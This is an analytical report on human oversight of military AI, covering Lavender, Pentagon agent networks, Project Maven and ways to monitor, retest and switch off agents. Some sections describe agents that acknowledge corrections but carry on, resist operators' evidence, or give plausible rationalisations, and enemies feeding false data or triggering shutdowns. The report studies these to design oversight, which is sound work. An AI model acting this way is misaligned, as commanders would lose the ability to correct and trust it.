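Yuval Abraham based his 2024 account on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that at the start of the war the army treated its output almost as if it were a human decision. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and reviewed dozens a day. He felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

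That check removes women whom the program marked wrongly, on the assumption that the armed groups have no women in those roles, but it passes every wrongly marked man. If the program was right about 90% of the time, as the officers said, someone who reviewed 50 names a day would see about five wrong ones and approve any men among them.

The army rejected this account and said that Lavender was only a database, not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the definitions in international law and complied with further restrictions in the army's orders.

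The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if the army required an independent examination and officers spent only 20 seconds on it. The army has not published records of how long analysts spent on each name or how many names they rejected, which would help settle the matter. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that Israel and the United States both keep a person in the loop in a way that makes real control improbable. For Gaza, however, the paper relies largely on press reports and commentary on them, so it does not independently confirm what the officers said.

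### When an agent changes the priorities

In the Patriot and Lavender cases, a person could accept or reject each target. An agent that manages priorities can affect many decisions before anyone sees a target.

Richard and colleagues separate command, which sets the aim and the starting conditions, from control, which adjusts those conditions as events unfold. In one of their scenarios, an agent coordinates several levels of headquarters and reorders priorities by itself as the situation changes. Adjusting priorities is control, so the agent is doing part of the commander's job. The staff delegated this work when they connected the agent and began to work from its list of priorities, although no officer had signed an order to do so.

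Suppose a commander orders his staff to guard a bridge until a convoy has crossed, and then to support an attack in the north. At noon the agent moves two surveillance drones from the bridge to the north. It may have read a report that the convoy crossed early, and so saved an hour. Or it may have treated the northern attack as the real purpose of the order and the bridge as a minor task, leaving the convoy about to cross unwatched. In both cases, the commander's screen shows two drones moving north.

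Watching the result won't settle it quickly either. If nobody attacks the convoy, the misreading goes unnoticed and the agent may repeat it the next day. Meanwhile, the lower headquarters rearrange their own units around the move, making it increasingly hard to reverse.

The commander needs to see which part of his order the agent was applying and which report led it to act, so that he can check the report himself. A written explanation from the agent is less useful, because a language model can produce a convincing reason for whichever action it took. A simpler protection is to decide in advance which priorities the agent may change. For example, it might be free to reschedule fuel deliveries but need an officer's approval to take surveillance away from a moving convoy. The commander would then be delegating deliberately again, but only for the changes that somebody thought to list.

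An agent can also take over decisions by choosing which sources to check, because that determines what evidence the commander will weigh. If it checks radar but not the reports of a nearby patrol, the commander can reject every option it offers and still never learn what the patrol saw.

### Who could halt the newer American systems

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. This would reverse what happens when an officer is too busy to respond. In the earlier example, the 192 recommendations that the four officers have no time to check can wait if each one needs approval, but all of them go ahead if the system acts unless somebody objects. Proceeding without an answer makes sense for harmless steps such as pointing a camera, which the doctrine's "actions" may include. For strikes, however,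 supervision would be weakest when the fighting was heaviest.

According to NDTV, the doctrine also warns forces against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It leaves commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas. The local commander would therefore presumably be the one to halt a system, whether or not he would be legally liable for failing to. That responsibility gives him a reason to intervene, but it does not ensure that he has the time or information to do it well.

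According to the Department of War, Agent Network is supposed to leave every decision with commanders, so a commander can stop any strike it suggests. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with three regional commands, and the contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, which builds software for coordinating agents. If an agent began to misread a type of report in all three regions, a commander in one region could ignore the agent, but someone else would have to correct or disconnect it for the others. The June announcement promises oversight but does not specify who would do this.

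The number of agents makes this more pressing, because operators must notice a misbehaving agent before they can halt it. Stanley (2026), who runs the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in May in *Written Statement for the Record* that the department had deployed more than 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. Many of these agents do paperwork such as searching the US Code, so the figure is weak evidence of how widely agents are used in targeting. But a defence intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing them all would be nearly impossible, according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

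Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, but it does not exist yet. Vincent reports that its approved mission is mainly to build and sustain uncrewed systems for the rest of the armed forces. Yet Hegseth calls it a combatant command, a term for headquarters that direct operations. If it only supplies drones, a regional commander could stop using a faulty model in his region, and the new command could withdraw it everywhere. If it also runs operations, one four-star officer would be responsible for fielding drones quickly, using them and deciding when to ground them.

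That choice remains open. It is unclear how the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would work with the services' own programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not back it. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that, for now, an office for uncrewed systems outranks every official except the secretary and his deputy on purchasing. The office could probably hold back a bad software update, but the local commander has to deal with a drone already over a battlefield.

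The answer is simpler in Latin America and the Caribbean. US Southern Command set up a separate organisation, also called Autonomous Warfare Command, in April 2026 (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It is under one regional commander, General Francis Donovan, who can order his forces to stop using a system.

### Does better accuracy justify less supervision?

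Some machines work better when people leave them alone. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the best angle for leaving the deck and a pilot who corrects it is more likely to crash. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* and concludes that a person in the loop can create a false sense of security and that armed forces should put more effort into testing, training and design.

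Stanley made a similar claim about targeting when he told Congress that advanced AI can search large amounts of data faster, "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". He also said that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks. He gave no error rates for the software or the analysts.

Even if he is right, whether a staff can safely drop its checks depends on how good the checks are. Suppose a program is wrong about 10% of targets and officers catch 60% of its mistakes, so 4% of strikes hit the wrong target. If a new version is wrong about only 5% of targets but the staff stops checking, 5% of strikes hit the wrong target, which is a worse result. But if tired officers were catching only 20% of the old program's mistakes, 8% of strikes were hitting the wrong target, and the new program does better unchecked. The case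 for less supervision is therefore strongest where supervision has already become a formality, but a commander in that position could also improve the supervision.

Speed also complicates the comparison. A staff that picks 20 targets a day and is wrong about 10% of them makes two mistakes, while software that picks 200 and is wrong about 5% makes ten. If the extra strikes were necessary and would have happened anyway, the software has reduced harm. If they happened only because the software found more targets, more people have died by mistake even though the error rate was lower. Küsters and Conradie see no evidence that AI targeting has lowered civilian casualties.

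The Pentagon would struggle to produce such evidence. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the programme for tracking civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform. The Navy can see within seconds of a catapult launch whether the computer was right, and it can repeat the launch thousands of times under nearly the same conditions, but the attacker in an air strike may never find out who was in the building.

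More automation could still help supervisors. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This could help because the software and the system that proposed the target would use different information, so they would be less likely to make the same mistake. It would also let the four officers use their 48 proper checks on targets where something looks wrong.

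Commanders can measure whether their staff is an effective check on a system. A high approval rate doesn't show this, because it rises both when the system improves and when officers stop checking its recommendations, as Richard and colleagues note. They recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why. A commander could also plant 20 wrong recommendations in an exercise where recommendations arrive at wartime pace. Officers who find 18 are a useful safeguard, but if they find only three, the commander should slow the system down or add officers before relying on their review.

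## Detecting change in service, retesting and switching off

A commander who plants wrong recommendations in a March exercise learns how well the staff supervise the system as it behaves then. By June the system may behave differently, even though the staff still use it for the same task. Test results go out of date for the same reason, so somebody has to notice when the system in service no longer matches the one the testers examined.

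### How an approved system changes

Updates are the easiest change to see, because the version number goes up when a supplier releases a new version of a model or engineers retrain a recognition program on new images. Some systems also learn in service, adjusting their own settings with no release to mark the change. An agent can change while its model stays fixed, because it stores notes from earlier work and uses them later. It can also acquire new tools or helper agents after approval. Sometimes only the surroundings change. When the fishing season fills a strait with small boats, the same program has to process scenes that its testers never tried.

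Armed forces normally manage change through version control. They freeze the approved software, record each declared change and retest after important ones. This works well for a retrained recognition program but much less well for an agent with a memory, such as the one in Richard and colleagues' scenario that keeps a naval task group's map of ships.

Suppose that at 02:00 the radar picks up a slow contact near a fishing ground, and the agent guesses that it is a fishing boat and marks it as one on the map. The next watch treats the entry as a sighting. The agent relies on the entry too, so it sends the patrol aircraft elsewhere, and by the afternoon it has labelled two more contacts as fishing boats because they are sailing with the first. The testers never saw these entries, which now influence where the agent looks. Nothing prompts a retest, because the software is still the version that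 officials approved.

Wiping the memory after each watch would restore the system the testers examined, but the navy bought the agent so that each watch could inherit the picture from the last. Tagging every entry with its source and time would be better, because the officer could then see that "fishing boat" was a guess from 02:00. The agent has to write the tag when it creates the entry, and Richard and colleagues find that deployed systems rarely do this.

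Newer Pentagon rules on record-keeping don't fill the gap. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to record the models, versions and main datasets they use to generate or test software. These records should help engineers trace faults in code that AI helped to write, but they wouldn't show what an agent had recently stored in its memory.

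### From baseline to return to service

Richard and colleagues collect methods for detecting and correcting such changes, many of them from recent research that nobody has validated in military command. Together, the methods suggest a procedure that a navy could follow with the ship-mapping agent.

The navy first needs a baseline, which testers can get by running the same task repeatedly. Suppose that in 90% of several thousand runs, the agent checks a contact against a second sensor before identifying it. If nothing has changed, the number of checks in 100 similar cases at sea will vary by chance, but will usually fall between 84 and 96. If monitoring software counts only 75, something has probably changed.

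Setting the threshold for an alarm is harder. The range from 84 to 96 covers about two standard deviations on either side of the average. Software that tracked 20 such measures every day would raise about one false alarm a day at this limit. A limit of three standard deviations would reduce that to about one every 18 days, but the software would miss smaller changes. Even at the wider limit, the Pentagon would get more than 3,000 false alarms a day if it monitored all of its 60,000 agents this way. Richard and colleagues list the choice of threshold among the main unresolved problems.

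Some monitors keep updating the baseline from recent behaviour, so they miss slow change. If the rate of second checks falls by half a percentage point a week, each week looks much like the last, but after 40 weeks the rate has dropped from 90% to 70%. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system and regularly give it a sample of the live inputs. A growing difference between the copy and the agent at sea suggests that stored memory is affecting the agent. The copy can't reveal a changed environment, since both would misread an unfamiliar kind of boat in the same way. To detect that kind of change, the navy has to compare the map with the real ships, perhaps by sending a helicopter to look at 20 contacts a week.

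When an alarm sounds, the monitoring team reports it to someone with the power to act. That person might restrict the agent at once, for example by letting it display contacts but not redirect aircraft. Meanwhile, engineers can replay the recorded case, removing stored entries one at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. They may find a good reason for the behaviour. For instance, an agent should consult a radar less once it has learned that the radar produces false echoes.

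If the engineers find a bad entry, deleting it may not be enough. Suppose the 02:00 contact was a patrol boat. The officer corrects the map, but the agent has already sent a summary to a planning agent, which still counts three fishing boats. Restoring yesterday's memory would remove the mistake, but also everything true that the agent has recorded since. The engineers therefore have to find and correct whatever depended on the entry. They then retest the agent on the affected tasks and record a new baseline before the navy lifts the restriction.

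### What US policy requires after a change

Directive 3000.09 contains parts of this procedure, but only for weapons. Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, the Department of Defense requires appropriate testing of any further change to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers must also look for new "operating states" (statuses of the system) and examine the weapon's behaviour in each, as required by the Pentagon's director of operational testing. For example, if engineers gave an armed drone a new mode that sends it home when fuel runs low, testers would examine that mode. They might also have to repeat the operational test of the whole drone, because the new mode could make it break off an attack.

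The Congressional Research Service reads the rule as covering changes that result from machine learning. That reading is sensible but hard to apply to memory. An agent would need retesting after every watch if each stored entry created a new operating state, but its memory could grow for years without a retest if no entry did. The directive sets no rule for the cases in between. The directive's monitoring duty would not cover the agent in the example, because a map of ships is not a weapon.

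In February 2020, the defense secretary made a broader commitment by adopting five ethical principles for AI. The last, that AI should be "governable", requires engineers to design it to fulfil its intended functions while being able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. People must also have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It makes sense to require both, because an off switch is little use to a crew that cannot tell that anything is wrong. The wording also covers unintended behaviour that helps the mission, such as the imagined navy drone's low passes behind ships. But the principle does not specify who has to switch a system off or when.

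### Approvals that expire

An approval normally lasts until somebody declares a change. Richard and colleagues recommend defining conditions under which the evidence behind the approval expires. For the ship-mapping agent, these might be a date, a set number of watches, an alarm from the monitoring software or a connection to a new sensor.

Suppose the agent's behaviour has a 3% chance each week of moving outside the range that testers saw. The chance that the test results still describe it after *n* weeks is 0.97ⁿ, or 91% after three weeks, 69% after twelve and 45% after half a year. An official who wanted to stay above 90% would let the approval run for three weeks. Nobody knows the true weekly figure for a new agent, so it makes sense to start with short approvals and lengthen them if monitoring shows that the agent changes slowly.

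Renewal need not mean repeating every test. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers seek advance approval for a limited range of modifications, and Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea. A navy could approve routine additions to the agent's memory in advance but require a new test before connecting another sensor. Hegseth's counter-drone memo already permits "time-bound" approvals, according to the release that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted.

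Somebody also has to be responsible for the uncertainty that remains. They need the monitoring reports, money for retests and the authority to suspend the system, but these are often split between different people. The task group commander sees how the agent behaves but cannot pay for trials, while the programme office ashore can pay but knows only what the ships report. A workable arrangement would make the office responsible, let the commander suspend the agent at any time, and have the approval lapse automatically if the office does nothing. The three Pentagon projects that could not tell congressional auditors whether anyone would monitor their systems had probably not assigned this responsibility to anyone.

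### A proposed score for human control

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) treats human control as a quantity that rises and falls during a mission and that a commander could follow on a dashboard. The framework is for agents that interpret orders in ordinary language and plan their own steps. It names six ways of losing control over them and assigns each a measure from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

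| Failure | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an order to mean something the operator did not intend | 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning, over a set of orders |
| Correction absorption | The agent acknowledges a correction but largely carries on as before | (Actual change ÷ intended change) ÷ target, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Belief resistance | The agent gives its own evidence more weight than the operator's word | 1 − (largest gap between agent's and operator's confidence ÷ largest gap allowed) |
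| Commitment irreversibility | Many small actions add up to something nobody can undo | 1 − (total irreversibility of actions so far ÷ budget), with each action scored from 0 to 1 |
| State divergence | The operator's knowledge of the agent is out of date | 1 − (time since last confirmed update ÷ longest time allowed) |
| Cascade severance | Agents treat one another as faulty and become harder to correct | Share of agents that respond correctly to test commands and follow their last orders |

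The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six scores, so one bad result lowers it even if the other five are good. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 people check the agents more often. From 0.4 to 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions. From 0.2 to 0.4 they suspend attacks and need permission for each action, and below 0.2 they enter a safe state, for example by returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so the agents cannot bypass them through their own planning.

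Sahoo divides the work into three parts. Prevention includes testing before deployment and setting the irreversibility budget. Detection relies on the score and on probes, which are small, harmless commands that the agent cannot distinguish from routine orders. Correction includes restricting agents, resetting conclusions that came from a bad source and reviewing what went wrong. Five kinds of institution share these duties. Developers build in the measurements, procurement agencies check them before purchase, and commanders set budgets and respond to alerts. National regulators set standards and audit compliance, while international bodies develop norms and collect anonymised lessons.

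An invented mission shows how the score works. Eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false data about an important target. At minute 28 the commander tells them to ignore it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target area, so its correction ratio is 0.4. Sahoo turns this into a measure of 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With the other five measures, the score is

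min(0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80, 1.0) = 0.58

and the drones may take only reversible actions. At the start of the same mission, however, a correction ratio of 0.92 gives a measure of 0.92, which implies a target of 1. If the target were still 1 at minute 28, the measure would be 0.40, and so would the score. The response would be the same, but only just, since anything lower would suspend attacks and require permission for every action. The last of the six values also looks too high. If one drone in eight was not following its orders, it should be 0.875.

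These slips are easy to fix, but they show how much depends on settings that nobody has calibrated. Sahoo reports no experiment with the framework and acknowledges that the measures need empirical calibration. The first measure needs a numerical distance between two meanings, which will be hard to define. The third treats disagreement as lost control even when the agent is right and the operator is wrong. Taking the lowest value also produces more false alarms. If each measure had an independent 2% chance of being falsely low at any reading, at least one would be falsely low in about 11% of readings. Armed forces could try the probes and the external limits without adopting the whole score.

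### Switching off during combat

An order to stop may not reach a system where communications are poor or absent, yet the Congressional Research Service notes that one attraction of autonomous weapons is that they could operate in such places. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its set time and area must either break off or get further instructions from the operator, so if the link is down it has to break off.

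Its next step is less obvious. A drone that flies home may lead the enemy to its base, one that circles will run out of fuel, and one that lands may be captured and studied by enemy engineers. Sahoo would limit an agent to reversible actions whenever it missed a scheduled update. A similar rule might let a drone attack for only 20 minutes after its last contact. That would limit the harm from an undetected fault, but an enemy who learned the rule would know how long to jam the link.

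Switching a system off also harms a unit that has come to depend on it. If the commander of an air base shuts down its only anti-drone gun after one strange shot, the base has no defence against the next attack. Sahoo's restriction to reversible actions would have the same effect, since nobody can take back a shot. The commander needs an intermediate setting, such as requiring a person to confirm each shot. The task group can return to plotting ships by hand only if its sailors still practise, and the Patriot crews' neglected skills suggest they might not. Switching the agent off without warning for a day during an exercise would show whether the sailors can manage without it.

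An enemy may try to trigger the shutdown, a tactic Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". The enemy could feed drones odd data to lower their score, or forge evidence against a working sensor so that the commander discards accurate information. It could also make healthy drones look faulty, so that the others exclude them. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret, varying them at random within approved limits and including such attacks in tests. But random thresholds would also make it harder for commanders to predict when their own drones will stop. Cautious automatic shutdown is therefore much better suited to a peacetime patrol, where an hour's pause does little harm, than to a gun under attack.

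### Reporting incidents

A crew that discovers a fault protects only itself unless other users hear of it. In civil aviation, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able since 1976 to report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, provided there was no accident or crime. Accident investigators publish their findings, and regulators can order every operator of an aircraft type to correct a fault.

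The US armed forces use some of the same methods. They separate safety investigations from legal ones and can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force has a voluntary reporting scheme for aircrews. But much of what they learn stays inside the services, and they grade mishaps mainly by injuries and the cost of damage. An agent that mislabelled three boats without hurting anyone would rank very low on that scale, although the same fault could be serious on another ship.

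Sahoo would require a review whenever the control score fell below 0.6, even if nobody was harmed. This would catch near misses without relying on people to report them. Technical details would remain classified, but civilian overseers would learn that an incident had occurred, who was accountable and what had changed afterwards. The same review would look for causes and assign responsibility, which works against its purpose because people who expect punishment tend to say less. International aviation rules keep accident investigation separate from blame for this reason.

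Sahoo also proposes that states report incidents to each other, as in aviation, so that one does not mistake another's loss of control for a deliberate attack. Airlines benefit from sharing faults because they fly the same aircraft, but a government that explained exactly why its drones had failed would be telling its enemies how to make them fail again. It could more safely say only that a drone had crossed the border out of control, though the neighbour would still have to decide whether to believe it.

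## Putting a system to a use it was not built for

Software that monitors a system for changes in its behaviour may raise no alarm when people give the system a different job without changing it. The imagined navy did this when it connected its ship-recognition software to a missile battery.

### Routes to a new use

The navy repurposed its software by adding a data connection. An engineer might need only an afternoon to link two systems this way, and engineers can also connect new data sources to a system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. The number has since grown, and testers cannot try every combination of sources.

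A commander can give the same tool a new mission. Breaking Defense quoted an academic as saying that the team that developed Maven to track terrorists was now applying its technology to conflict with advanced states. A state's army has tanks, decoys and jammers that insurgents lack.

A new theatre brings different weather, vehicles and civilians, even if the mission stays the same. A transfer to another agency or an ally also changes these conditions, and the new user may receive the software without the testers' knowledge of its weak points. NATO allies already use Maven, and the Pentagon is extending it to the National Guard Bureau, according to Harper. *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the command responsible for defending North America told DefenseScoop it wanted to broaden its use of Maven for homeland defence. Most of the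 people and vehicles the system searched through in that role would be American and civilian.

Contractors can also place a general-purpose model in a military workflow. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a 2026 history of Project Maven, says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models such as Claude, and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). These figures measure speed and don't show whether the additional targets were as well chosen.

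### Why an old test score does not carry over

Suppose a program looks for military trucks in drone video. It detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. Testers try it on a battlefield where 20% of vehicles are military trucks. A commander then uses it in a region where only 0.5% are.

| | Battlefield | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles examined | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Military trucks among them | 4,000 | 100 |
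| Trucks correctly flagged | 3,800 | 95 |
| Other vehicles wrongly flagged | 800 | 995 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 83% | 9% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 95% | 95% |

An officer who learned on the battlefield to trust the alerts would be wrong more than nine times in ten if he trusted them in the new region, even though the software and its accuracy score are the same in both places.

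If the program detects a fraction *d* of targets and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everything else, and targets make up a fraction *b* of all objects, then

share of alerts that are right = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is small, most alerts are false unless *f* is also very small. To get back to 83% in the new region, engineers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

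Something similar may have happened in Ukraine. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after it was deployed there. At that rate, a search of 500 square kilometres would give analysts 5,000 false detections to sort through. The figure does not measure what share of all detections were wrong, which would also depend on how many real targets were in the area.

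The program's error rates often get worse after the move, although the table assumes they stay the same. Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. She recounts in an interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that the algorithms were poorly suited to snow and tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American staff collected more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight.

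A new use can also make the same software more reliable. Manson describes an argument she heard that, in a Pacific war, almost everything left in a section of sea would be hostile if civilian ships had time to leave. If 90% of the remaining ships were hostile, the program in the table would be right in more than 99% of its alerts. But officials told her that they might then accept algorithms that could detect a ship but not identify it. Such an algorithm would flag a fishing boat that had missed the warning as readily as a destroyer.

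### Project Maven, from drone video to strikes

Maven's expansion began early. The 2017 memo that assigned the team to work on drone video also had the much broader aim of integrating AI "more effectively across operations", as Probasco (2024) notes in *Building the Tech Coalition*. By December 2017 the software was in use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, according to Manson's account, cited by Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*. Its developers first trained the Somali version on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

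Colonel Cukor, who ran the project, wanted more than labelled video. He imagined a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot and use its coordinates for a strike. Manson says this idea was controversial within his own team. She told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that much of Cukor's effort went into bypassing the intelligence organisations and bringing AI straight to operations. After Google let its contract lapse, he took the idea to Palantir, which joined the project years before winning its 2024 contract for the Maven Smart System.

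A strike in October 2019 shows the danger of treating a detection as a reason to attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State's leader in the Syrian village of Barisha when Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm workers on their way home from an olive press and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who was with them. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

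As far as Shabibi's account shows, the software worked correctly, since there was a vehicle on the road. But the commander needed to know whether the people in it were a threat, and software that recognises vehicles cannot determine that. It is unclear what else anyone checked before the helicopters fired.

The 18th Airborne Corps then made Maven a targeting tool. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reports that at an Army base in North Carolina in the summer of 2020, the software searched satellite images and proposed a target. Soldiers confirmed that it was a disused tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

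This event and the corps' later exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, are the best-documented tests of Maven. Probasco, a former Navy officer, reports that developers worked in 90-day cycles, each linked to an exercise that served as an operational test. The exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Soldiers once noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and developers quickly improved it.

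The corps eventually matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, which is impressive, although it compares an exercise with a war. The exercises also give later users little to check the software against, because the corps set goals instead of fixed requirements and its commander, General Michael Kurilla, measured progress by how efficiently it found and struck targets. This approach let developers change direction when they learned something, but efficiency in an exercise is a poor guide to how many civilian cars the software will flag in a city.

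By February 2024 the technology was supporting strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, according to Central Command's chief technology officer, as cited by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. In May 2024 a five-year contract opened the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, Albon (2024) reports in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

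On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a lasting place in the defence budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was already using the system. Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear accountability, according to DefenseScoop. He also told officials to adjust the timetable if any step in the transition would harm delivery to the troops.

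Harper reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. The system therefore spread fastest while the department was still arranging its oversight. No official has publicly confirmed that the department met the September deadline.

The public record shows who started, championed and paid for Maven, but not whether anyone decided that software meant to save analysts time was accurate enough to help choose what to strike. A record of such a decision may be classified. The programme's budget is classified, according to Lawfare, and a Pentagon spokesperson declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about the transition, citing operational security.

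Maven's effect on civilians is just as hard to determine. Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's arrival and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation. Deaths per strike therefore rose by about a third. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. The figures cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but the figures don't show that it increased harm either.

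At the end of March 2026 the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a part in a strike on an Iranian girls' school that killed more than 170 people, mostly children, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. No finding appears to be public.

### Which new uses trigger a review

Whether a new use requires a fresh review depends largely on whether the system counts as a weapon. The table shows how American policy applies to the navy's ship-recognition software.

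| New use | Does it trigger a new review? |
|---|---|
| Analysts use it in a different strait | Not under Directive 3000.09, because the software is not a weapon |
| It supplies names for a missile battery's target list, and an officer chooses each target | No senior review; new tests if officials treat the software as part of the weapon |
| The battery fires by itself at ships the software identifies | Yes, unless it qualifies for an exemption such as supervised defence |
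| Officials approve that battery, and it then moves to waters full of ferries | Yes, if they judge the surroundings or targets substantially different |
| An ally receives the software | The ally's own rules apply |

The move to the target list changes the consequences of an error the most, yet it may not bring high-level scrutiny. Maven is in a similar position. CSIS explains that a user can select a target the AI has detected, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

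If only 9% of alerts are correct, the officer needs enough time and evidence to reject the other 91%.

American officers disagree about whether Maven is a weapon system, according to The Cipher Brief. One Navy officer told Manson that soldiers who use it for decisions leading to an attack should train as if it were one. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official similarly distinguished a platform that shares information from one that commands forces, and said that it would be "a big deal" if Maven's new status moved it from the first role to the second.

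When a command first uses a system's labels to choose what to strike, that should require a review, even if a person approves each strike and the code is years old. Basing reviews on the decisions the output informs would be better than treating all such software as a weapon, since the same platform also tracks trucks and weather.

### When reuse is the default

Pentagon policy now encourages people to find new uses for existing software. The instruction on software that took effect on 8 September 2026 lists "Default to Enterprise Reuse" among its basic principles. According to MeriTalk, the services and agencies must give priority to software they already have, open-source software and commercial products over building or buying something new. They must also share the code they write themselves, with exemptions for some classified, intelligence and military code. It is unclear how much targeting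 software those exemptions cover.

This is good policy for ordinary code. A program that converts map coordinates works the same over Iran as over Ohio, and if 50 teams use it, one team's correction can help the other 49. The Maven Smart System also spares officers from moving data between systems by hand, which can introduce errors.

A trained recognition program's old test results may not hold in a new place. A team that receives a working program with a 95% score could easily assume somebody else has already done the testing.

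The instruction offers some protection against this mistake. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that each service or agency must set risk requirements for every AI capability according to its particular use, verify before deployment that performance benchmarks are sufficient, and keep monitoring them afterwards. These requirements also cover software that the weapons directive does not. But officials could disagree about whether moving an existing capability to a new region counts as a new deployment, and they could choose the wrong benchmark. If the benchmark were 95% of vehicles classified correctly, the system in the truck example would pass in both places.

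The records that the instruction requires would also help. If a file lists the datasets used to test a program, an officer in a foggy strait can see that all the images came from clear weather. But the file has to reach the officer along with the program. It would also need to state which decisions the program is approved to support, which the published description of the rule does not mention.

Some new uses need little of this caution. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, suggests using decision-support software to plan ammunition resupply. A bad recommendation might leave an artillery battery short of shells, which could be very serious in a battle, but the crew would notice and could report it. If a false alert leads to a strike, nobody may ever discover the error.

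### Controls on new uses

The simplest control is a written purpose that specifies the task, the place, the kinds of target and the decisions the output may influence. Its value depends on how narrow it is. Almost any military use would fit Maven's 2017 aim of integrating AI across operations. With a purpose such as "flag vehicles in drone video for analysts to review, with no direct use in targeting", someone would at least have had to ask permission before the 2020 exercise.

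A named owner must also compare actual use with that purpose. From 2022, several Pentagon organisations shared responsibility for Maven. Feinberg's order moved oversight of the Maven Smart System to the department's AI office, which makes it clearer whom to ask. However, an office in Washington cannot easily see what more than 100,000 people do with a platform, and it has a reason to welcome growth. Each command that adopts a new use should therefore name an officer responsible for that use, while the central office remains responsible for the software. The officer needs the authority to refuse a connection, or they will be blamed for uses they could not prevent.

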